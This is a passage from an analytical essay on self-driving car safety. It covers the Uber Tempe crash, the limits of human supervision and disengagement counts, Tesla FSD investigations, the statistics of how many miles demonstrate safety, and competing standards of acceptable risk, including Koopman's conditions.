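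Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when the wait began. If braking within the software's limit could not prevent the collision after the delay, the car only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

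The driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, a car using the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator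 in each car about five months earlier. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The company had a camera pointed at every driver but seldom reviewed the video. Its occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in under a year, which should have suggested that the problem was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

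Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A manager could reasonably have concluded that other drivers were mostly at fault. Only someone who looked directly for the software's weakness with jaywalkers and the test drivers' phone use would have seen them.

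### What helps supervisors

Training can teach people to take over well, but nothing in the Tempe crash suggests that a longer course would have kept the driver's eyes on the road. She had completed Uber's three-week course, which included emergency handling and motorised dummies on a closed track, and had then driven the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor.

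Shift limits address fatigue, not complacency. Before the crash, Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half. Afterwards, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Waymo also has a fatigue management programme, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). These precautions are sensible, but the Tempe driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes before the crash, and attention in the simulator studies fell within a similar time.

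If a second person watched independently and each person caught 90% of errors, the two would together catch 99%, which would make the public ten times safer in the worked example above. But people tend to put in less effort when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In Cymek's own experiments, pairs did better when one person inspected images after the other, but a moving car does not allow a second inspection.

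Those aviation studies probably understate the value of a second person in a test car. The second person can handle the logging, so the driver does not have to look at a screen. The driver would also find it much harder to watch television for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat. Uber restored the second operator when it resumed testing in December 2018.

Uber also added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. This system would very likely have interrupted the behaviour seen in Tempe. It would do less for someone who watches the road without expecting to act, like the drivers who crashed on the test track. Drowsiness also needs separate detection. The monitoring system in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), for example, covers only inattention.

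Real weapons are rare in airport baggage, so airports insert fake ones into the X-ray images to give screeners more to find. A test company could do the same for its supervisors with surprise failures in a simulator, before or between shifts. Causing failures in a real car on a public road would create the danger that the supervisor is there to prevent.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to human control. California required test companies to report disengagements each year, and journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. This figure does not measure the software's error rate, because it omits errors that people didn't catch and includes many takeovers that had nothing to do with danger.

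A simple count of disengagements gives equal weight to the two that occurred in the last 20 minutes of the Tempe trip. In one, the system alerted the driver that it was switching off, and she took over three seconds later without incident. The other occurred when the driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

An inattentive supervisor can make the disengagement figure look better. If the software makes 100 serious errors and an alert supervisor catches 99, the log shows 99 disengagements. A distracted supervisor who catches 90 logs 9% fewer disengagements but misses ten errors instead of one. A company that wants a good ranking can also lower the figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, or by testing on easy roads.

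Disengagement rates also depend heavily on what a company counts. Apple's report for 2018 included more than one disengagement per mile for the earlier part of the period. From July, Apple counted only those it considered important, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one per 2,000. The software may also have improved, but it is very unlikely to have improved by a factor of thousands.

Engineers can still learn from individual disengagements by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, its cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulations predicted 29 more if drivers had not taken over. Nearly all 47 involved a mistake by another road user, so the figures do not measure how often drivers catch software errors. They do show how much a count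 of actual collisions can miss when someone is supervising the car. The method has the weaknesses of simulation, especially in predicting how other people would have reacted.

A takeover can also cause harm. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one.

### Customers as supervisors

Tesla's customers do most of its supervised driving. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets and highways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to supervise it throughout. Autopilot, an older and simpler product, mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead.

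A test company can select its safety drivers, train them, limit their hours and dismiss them if they use a phone. A Tesla owner gets no such training, can use the system when tired and may have to handle a new software version on the way to work. The car monitors the owner through a cabin camera and issues warnings. Owners have a strong interest in avoiding a crash, and many know their local roads well. But they bought the system to make driving easier, so unlike paid safety drivers, they have a reason to pay less attention.

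Having customers supervise the system produces data on a scale no test fleet has matched. Waymo drove over 20 million miles on public roads between 2009 and late 2020, mostly with trained operators. Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD by the end of 2025, about 350 times as far. Even a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would turn up about 70 times over that distance. However, the recordings are harder to interpret, because a customer who takes over may have seen a danger, disliked the route or wanted to go faster.

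Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has mostly used miles driven to describe what is required before removing supervision. In 2016 he expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles before approving full self-driving. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis that month, so it did not treat the figure as a condition for a small driverless service.

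Reaching a given amount of training data or a given collision rate in supervised cars would not establish that the software is safe without supervision, because neither figure shows how often it makes serious errors. If owners catch 99% of those errors, removing their supervision would multiply the uncaught errors by 100. To justify that step, Tesla would need to know how many of its customers' interventions were necessary and what would have happened without them.

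#### Tesla's case and its critics'

Tesla's strongest argument is that a person and a computer together can be safer than a person alone. The software monitors every direction without fatigue, while the owner corrects its mistakes. Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. If that difference holds under comparable conditions, supervised driving prevents harm while it gathers data, and the two goals largely stop conflicting.

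Critics doubt that the conditions are comparable. Tesla owners choose when to use the system, and those who turn it off in bad weather remove some of the most dangerous miles from its record. Their cars are also newer than the average American car. The comparison can therefore favour FSD even if the software does not make driving safer.

The newsletter Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the safety record is getting worse. Using federal reports, it counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 that involved Tesla's driver assistance and in which airbags deployed. Of these, 414 happened off the highway, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles driven and points to a shift toward city driving, which rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026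 report.

That shift is too small to explain much of the rise in crashes. Even if city miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles, the shift would raise the average crash rate by only about 7%. Total airbag crashes rose by roughly 170%, so nearly all of the increase must come from more driving, worse performance or less attentive owners. The federal count also appears to mix Autopilot with FSD, while the mileage shares cover FSD alone. Motorhead's figures justify asking Tesla for matching crash and mileage data, but they are not enough to determine whether the software has become more dangerous.

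The weakness in Tesla's approach is that it relies on owners to pay attention. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of fatal or damaging crashes as early as 2016. In December 2025 Musk said the latest version of FSD would allow drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic. By the formula, the software would have to improve enough to offset the additional errors that texting drivers miss.

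#### Investigations and deaths

Federal regulators have investigated both products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It opened an investigation of FSD that October after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that FSD had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

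Reports of deaths continued through 2026. A Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was engaged. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more cases from federal filings.

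Federal rules count a system as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the term does not mean that the software caused the crash. The driver may have already taken over. But a driver who takes over at the last moment may be responding to a situation the software created, as in Tempe.

Nobody has published a reliable total of deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot and FSD. The unofficial site Tesla Death listed 104 Autopilot deaths and 6 FSD deaths in late October 2026. *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a list on a separate site called Tesla Deaths, had 65 Autopilot deaths, including 2 with FSD, in November 2025. The later list has 39 more Autopilot deaths but only 23 more Tesla deaths overall, which suggests that the sites classify crashes differently as well as covering different periods.

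Tesla could resolve some of this uncertainty, but it redacts key parts of its federal reports. In the two cases that Popa describes, it withheld the reasons the cars had stopped. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software stopped the car by mistake, the driver stopped it, or something else went wrong, so they cannot work out which part of the supervision failed.

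## How much operation it takes to show that a system is safe

An analyst who judges driverless software by its road record has to know how far the fleet must drive before a good record is unlikely to be luck. The required distance depends mainly on how rare the harm is. It also depends on how much confidence in the system the analyst could justify beforehand, and on whether the software and roads have changed since.

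### The zero-event rule

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no events of the kind being counted. Suppose events occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, so that a fleet driving n miles expects rn of them. The Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of such events, puts the probability of none at e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 5%:

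e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one event per million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without one. A system with a rate of one event per million miles or worse would pass this test at most 5% of the time. But a system that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the system was safe.

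Nidhi Kalra's figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance changes a lot with the confidence level. It is about 420 million miles at 99% and 64 million at 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, sets no required confidence level. The standard's worked example uses 67%, which would require about 100 million miles.

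A safe fleet can easily fail a test that allows no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Even a fleet ten times as safe has a 26% chance.

### How events and severity change the distance

Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance for three kinds of harm and three goals, all at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
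|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths.

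To show an improvement, the fleet needs this distance:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

Here h is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no better than human drivers to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that is better an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, proving a small improvement takes a very long distance. Kalra and Paddock put the distance for a 5% reduction in deaths at 215 billion miles.

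Large improvements are much easier to show. By an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with one-fifth the death rate of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths. Passing would show only that the fleet's death rate was below the human rate, not that it was one-fifth as high.

The company has to decide how many deaths to allow before the test starts. Allowing one instead of none raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles. Suppose a company plans to allow none, but one death occurs and it extends the test to 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers then has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that a failed test of this type must start again from zero. Sequential tests, which let analysts check results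 as they come in, avoid the restart but usually have a longer minimum distance.

A fleet's record can provide strong evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. Over the 271 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, drivers at the 2013 national rates would have had about 209 reported injuries but only three deaths. If a fleet had 100 injuries over that distance, luck could not plausibly explain the shortfall, but even with no deaths it would not quite have the mileage that the zero-event rule requires. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark predicts, which is strong evidence about injuries.

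A fleet's death rate can be inferred from its injury rate only if the software's crashes have the same mix of severity as human crashes. In the human figures there is one death for about every 71 reported injuries. If that ratio also held for the software, a fleet with 80% fewer injuries would have about 80% fewer deaths. But software that avoids nearly all low-speed collisions and occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at 45 mph could have an excellent injury record and a poor death record.

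The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raised the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show they are as safe as human drivers from 173 million to 275 million miles. Injury and crash rates are less certain because many crashes go unreported.

### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian inference takes into account what the company learned before the car drove on public roads, which the zero-event rule ignores. An analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But a complete prior is hard to justify, and when the data contain few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior.

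Conservative Bayesian inference can start from a single statement of prior belief. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), that statement can be 90% confidence, before testing, that the car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the car's safety after the test.

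If nobody dies, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% only just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The update is then simple:

odds after = odds before × e^((h − g)n)

Here h is the human death rate, and the goal g is one hundredth of it. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, only about 2.1 times the prior odds. Every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds, so 69 million such miles are enough.

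| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the same formula. With a 95% prior, the company would not need to drive at all. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior, so most of the argument about safety is about whether the prior is justified. The comparison with 275 million miles is slightly misleading, because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, while the 95% in the zero-event rule is not.

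#### What could justify the prior

The most promising source of confidence is a separate safety system that checks the learned software and can bring the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, without machine learning. Simulation without failures would add to the confidence, as would a record of how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, were free of dangerous faults.

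In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) doubt that a safety monitor solves the problem, because dangerous situations can be hard to detect and resolve, and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the mistakes made by the particular car it monitors. They aim for the more modest goal of confidence in safety over a limited future period. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn experience with earlier systems into a prior, and recommend a neutral prior until a standard method exists.

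A death rate 100 times lower than the human one is also an extreme goal. It means one death per 9.2 billion miles, about 34 times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026, so no driverless fleet has driven far enough to show that similar cars achieved it. The human rate includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused. If the car's rate includes them too, even perfect software might not reach the goal. For a car on public roads, a prior confidence of 90% that it meets this goal seems very hard to defend.

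#### After a death

With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the distance required by the conservative calculation from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. A conventional test that allows one death requires 435 million. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the assumption by Zhao and colleagues that no car can have fewer than one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Under that assumption, a good car could be so safe that a death would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. If the analyst could justify a minimum rate of one death per 10¹² miles, the required distance would fall to about 920 million miles.

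In practice, the company may redesign the car after a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this could make the earlier data obsolete.

### Near misses and other leading indicators

Deaths and injuries are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses and hard braking, are meant to predict harm. They are far more common than crashes, so a fleet can measure them in much less time. Bishop and colleagues think the main difficulty is establishing how leading indicators relate to actual safety.

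A common measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting the moments below some threshold does not give the probability of a crash. Researchers estimate that probability with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most dangerous moments and extends it to a time to collision of zero, when the vehicles touch.

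Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters per million miles with less than a second to spare, and 100 with less than half a second. If the count keeps falling tenfold for each half second, there will be 10 collisions per million miles. The fleet may need only a few hundred thousand miles to measure the near misses well. But if the count falls by a factor of 50 over the last half second, because the car brakes hardest when a crash is closest, there will be only two collisions per million miles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this kind of extrapolation to predict crash frequency without crash records.

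According to Betschinske and colleagues, studies that applied extreme value theory to ordinary driving estimated collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less driving than a zero-event test needs. The accuracy of these estimates depended heavily on the measure of danger the researchers chose. Estimating death rates from collision rates requires a further estimate of severity, which has its own error.

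The extensive evidence on hard braking is mostly about roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's navigation with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for road type, ramps and lanes. The strength of the relationship differed more than tenfold between the states. If the model used natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1% more in California. The braking data were recent, while the crash data covered ten years. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a smaller study of eight signalised intersections that found a strong correlation between hard braking and rear-end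 crashes.

Drivers brake more and crash more at a bad merge, so these results help to find dangerous places. They do not show that a driver who brakes less is safer than one who brakes more on the same road. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would have improved its hard-braking figures while making its cars more dangerous. Any company that treats a leading indicator as a target could likewise improve the indicator while making its cars more dangerous.

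As in shadow mode, a fleet that relies on its own cars' perception will also miss close passes in which the software failed to detect the other person. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. There are still too few fatal driverless crashes to check that correlation for them. A rise in near-crashes is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weak evidence that deaths will fall.

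### Why past miles lose value

Failures cluster, but all these calculations treat one mile as much like another. A thousand cars in the same city on the same dry afternoon provide less evidence than their combined mileage suggests, because a weakness that appears only on wet roads will affect none of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that testing can even be futile when an analyst starts with too little confidence. If the analyst also suspects that failures cluster, a very long record without failures can lower confidence, because it begins to look like the result of easy conditions.

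#### New software and new cities

A company has a strong reason to change its software before it has driven far enough to prove anything about deaths. Waymo drove about 51 million rider-only miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles with a single version, during which its engineers could not fix any faults they found. The 3.9 million miles needed to show something about injuries would take a week.

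When a company updates a car's software or enters a new city, some of the old evidence can carry over. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before such a change, starting from the same 90% prior. If the company is certain that the car is no more dangerous than before, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million.

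The 80% result is more than twice the original 69 million miles because there was strong support for the original car being 100 times safer, while there is only 80% confidence that the changed car is no worse. A company could try to justify a fresh 90% prior for the new version, but it would need evidence about that version. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change in architecture or function can alter a system's behaviour significantly.

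Replaying old recordings can recover some of the lost evidence, but it works best when only the software has changed. A new camera, or the same camera in a different position, produces different images of the road, so the old recordings may no longer represent the car's input.

#### Imperfect logs

The value of a failure-free record also depends on how much detail the company would log if something went wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let the car carry out its plan or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. A detailed log shows which of these happened, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

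The coarse log is as good as a detailed one until the first failure, after which it can be badly misleading. In one example, the monitor first fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the analysis ignores the type of failure, about 10 billion more correct decisions appear to be enough to restore 95% confidence. The number rises to about 10 trillion when the type of failure is included.

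The result can be worse still if the analyst has evidence for a minimum overall failure rate but not for a minimum rate of each type. The evidence then leaves open the possibility that a good monitor fails only by raising false alarms and never misses a danger. If the monitor misses a danger, the most sceptical reading is that it was never a good monitor, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. An analyst with only the coarse log might keep testing without discovering this.

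Salako and Muhammad offer a partial remedy for logs that omit failure types, which is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. A log that records the types avoids this problem, but someone still has to classify each failure. When the monitor intervened, classifying the failure means simulating what would have happened without the intervention. The study does not model mistakes in these classifications. Its figures are illustrative and refer to software decisions, not miles or injuries, so they do not show how far a fleet must drive. They also apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

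Outsiders often don't know how far a company's vehicles have driven, let alone what types of failure they had. According to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures for their highly automated vehicles, and no national rule requires them to. Without those figures, outsiders cannot apply even the zero-event rule.

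## Choosing the standard: what counts as safe enough

Every mileage test needs a target rate of harm, which someone has to choose. Kalra and Paddock used the average American traffic death rate, but they could have used the rate for sober, attentive drivers or for the best driverless service. More driving data can't show which target is right, because that depends on how much risk people should have to accept, and from whom.

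Vehicle safety standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic failures in cars, which defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition allows some residual risk but sets no numerical limit. ISO 21448 therefore has developers set their own acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues list the main rationales it offers: positive risk balance, equivalence to existing systems, risk as low as reasonably practicable, and a ceiling based on natural death rates. European lawmakers have added a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

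The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 road deaths a year, and a company offers software that could do all the driving. Suppose also that everyone agrees on what would happen if the software made the same trips on the same roads.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 50 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 520 |
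| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

In 60 of the 600 deaths, the car would do something a careful driver would not, such as run a red light. These invented figures leave out uncertainty so that only the choice of standard matters.

### The candidate standards

#### Positive risk balance

A system has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than the human drivers it replaces. This standard comes from an ethics commission that reported to Germany's transport ministry in 2017. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the commission's rule that a licence requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission aimed to prevent harm completely in the long term, but it accepted technically unavoidable risks once the balance was positive. The German car industry has since adopted the standard as its main guide.

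This standard is appealing because it counts every death equally. Rejecting a system that meets it means choosing more deaths over fewer. The hypothetical software meets it easily, with 400 fewer deaths a year.

That result depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Suppose the company's cars also have automatic emergency braking, which alone would have cut deaths to 500 with humans driving. The driving software has then raised deaths by a fifth, from 500 to 600. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off, although their cars still crashed much less often than the average American car.

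ISO 21448 includes an example that uses human driving to set a numerical limit for a single hazard, emergency braking that triggers for no reason. This may not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 100 billion miles a year and cause 100,000 such collisions, the limit is one false activation per million miles. Adding a safety factor of two lowers the limit to one per 2 million miles. By the zero-event rule, showing that a system meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 6 million miles without a false activation.

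#### A careful and competent driver

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. Society prosecutes such drivers, so it is odd to approve a machine because it matches an average that their crashes raise. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

Nobody records how often careful and competent drivers crash. Analysts can remove drunk drivers' crashes from the statistics, but they would also have to remove the miles those people drove, which are much harder to estimate. The software fails if careful drivers would cause 500 deaths on the invented country's roads and passes if they would cause 700.

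An inspector can avoid this problem by judging crashes one at a time and asking whether a careful driver would have avoided each. The software then fails the test in 60 deaths, regardless of the total number. But this method gives no credit for crashes that the software avoids but a careful driver would not.

#### At least as good as existing systems

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. The existing system already achieves that level of safety, so there is little excuse for introducing something worse.

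Whether the hypothetical software passes depends on which system counts as comparable. It passes when compared with human-driven traffic, but fails when compared with a rival driverless service that would cause only 300 deaths. Approving it would still save 400 lives a year wherever the rival doesn't operate. If applied strictly, the rule could also protect the market leader from competitors that need time to catch up. Because the rule compares overall risk, lower risk to passengers can offset higher risk to cyclists.

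#### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has long required employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if removing it would cost grossly more than the risk justifies. Unlike the other standards, which require nothing more once a system reaches the threshold, ALARP requires further improvements as long as their cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

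Suppose better side cameras would prevent the 30 additional cyclist deaths. If they cost $60 million a year, or $2 million per death prevented, the company would almost certainly have to install them. If they cost $3 billion, or $100 million per death, it could probably leave them off. Two companies with identical safety records can therefore get different verdicts because one has a cheaper fix. A company also knows more than the regulator about what a fix would cost, and it has a reason to overstate the cost.

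#### A fixed ceiling on added risk

Railway engineers also use a principle called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year according to the railway standard. A new technology may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death.

The invented software would cause 6 deaths per 100,000 people, far above the limit of 1. Human drivers, at 10 per 100,000, exceed it by even more. If the software did only a tenth of the country's driving, it would cause 60 deaths, or 0.6 per 100,000, and would meet the limit on average. But the limit is meant to protect each individual. If 200,000 people cycle regularly, they would suffer 8 of the 60 deaths, a rate of 4 per 100,000, which is four times the limit.

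The ceiling is therefore good for identifying risk concentrated on a few people. But it is a poor test of whether to replace something already dangerous, because it doesn't count the deaths the new system prevents.

### Koopman's case against a net total

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but thinks it leaves out too much. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all American cars become autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. He expects the public to reject this outcome despite the 30,000 lives saved each year, and thinks they would have good reason to.

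Part of the objection is about who bears the risk. In a second example, robotaxi passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died in the United States in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean some 22,600 pedestrian deaths a year, though total road deaths would still fall by over two-fifths. Passengers would benefit while people who never chose to ride bore the added risk. Koopman and Widen point out that a 2020 European Commission ethics report rejected such trades, recommending that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before.

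Koopman also objects to negligent driving, even by a system that saves lives overall. A person who kills someone by running a red light can't escape guilt by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. Koopman and Widen want the same rule to apply to software, with the manufacturer responsible. They also wouldn't let a company ignore crashes that were legally someone else's fault. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being at fault. They want a system to do better than human drivers both on crashes it is to blame for and on all crashes.

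Koopman's alternative is a list of minimum conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars.
- It avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
- It does not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group.
- It has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
- It obeys the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to.
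- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- It conforms to the industry's safety and security standards.
- It does not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous.

A good result on one condition can't make up for failing another. Waymo likewise uses twelve criteria when it approves a release. The invented software meets Koopman's first condition but fails on cyclists and on red lights. It could also fail the last condition. If cheap rides led people to travel two-thirds more, deaths would return to 1,000 a year even though each mile was 40% safer.

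Koopman includes the recall condition because he thinks the absence of unreasonable risk, as regulators apply it in practice, is also too weak on its own. A recall normally targets a specific fault. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, there might be no specific fault to justify a recall, but the roads would be more dangerous.

#### How far the argument goes

Much of Koopman's essay predicts what the public will tolerate. That doesn't settle what it should tolerate, because people might reject a system that they would be better off accepting. The condition about groups is also hard to apply. Suppose an analyst checks 20 separate groups with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. Even if the system raises nobody's risk, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off. A regulator would have to name the groups in advance and decide how large an increase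 in risk counts.

The main reply is that requiring more than a net improvement leads to more deaths. Koopman and Widen trace the popular version of this argument to Kalra and Groves of RAND, who argued in 2017 for deploying cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers and estimated that waiting for near-perfection could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. In the invented country, suppose that engineers need six months to fix the problem with cyclists. Launching at once instead of waiting would result in 15 more cyclist deaths over those six months but 200 fewer deaths overall. Koopman partly concedes this, writing that acceptance may have to start with a system that saves somewhat fewer lives but meets the other conditions.

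The 40% saving is never certain at launch, though the arithmetic would be hard to dispute if it were. A company can find out that its cars run red lights long before it can measure their death rate, and running red lights is good reason to doubt a forecast of 40% fewer deaths. Before launch, Koopman's conditions on behaviour are therefore useful as evidence even to someone who cares only about total deaths. Once data from a large fleet have established the saving, the harm done by insisting on these conditions is much clearer, and the case for them has to rest on fairness.

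A company can often avoid the choice by narrowing the operational design domain. If it limited the hypothetical software to roads that cyclists rarely use until the fix was ready, it could save many of the same lives without putting cyclists at greater risk.

### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

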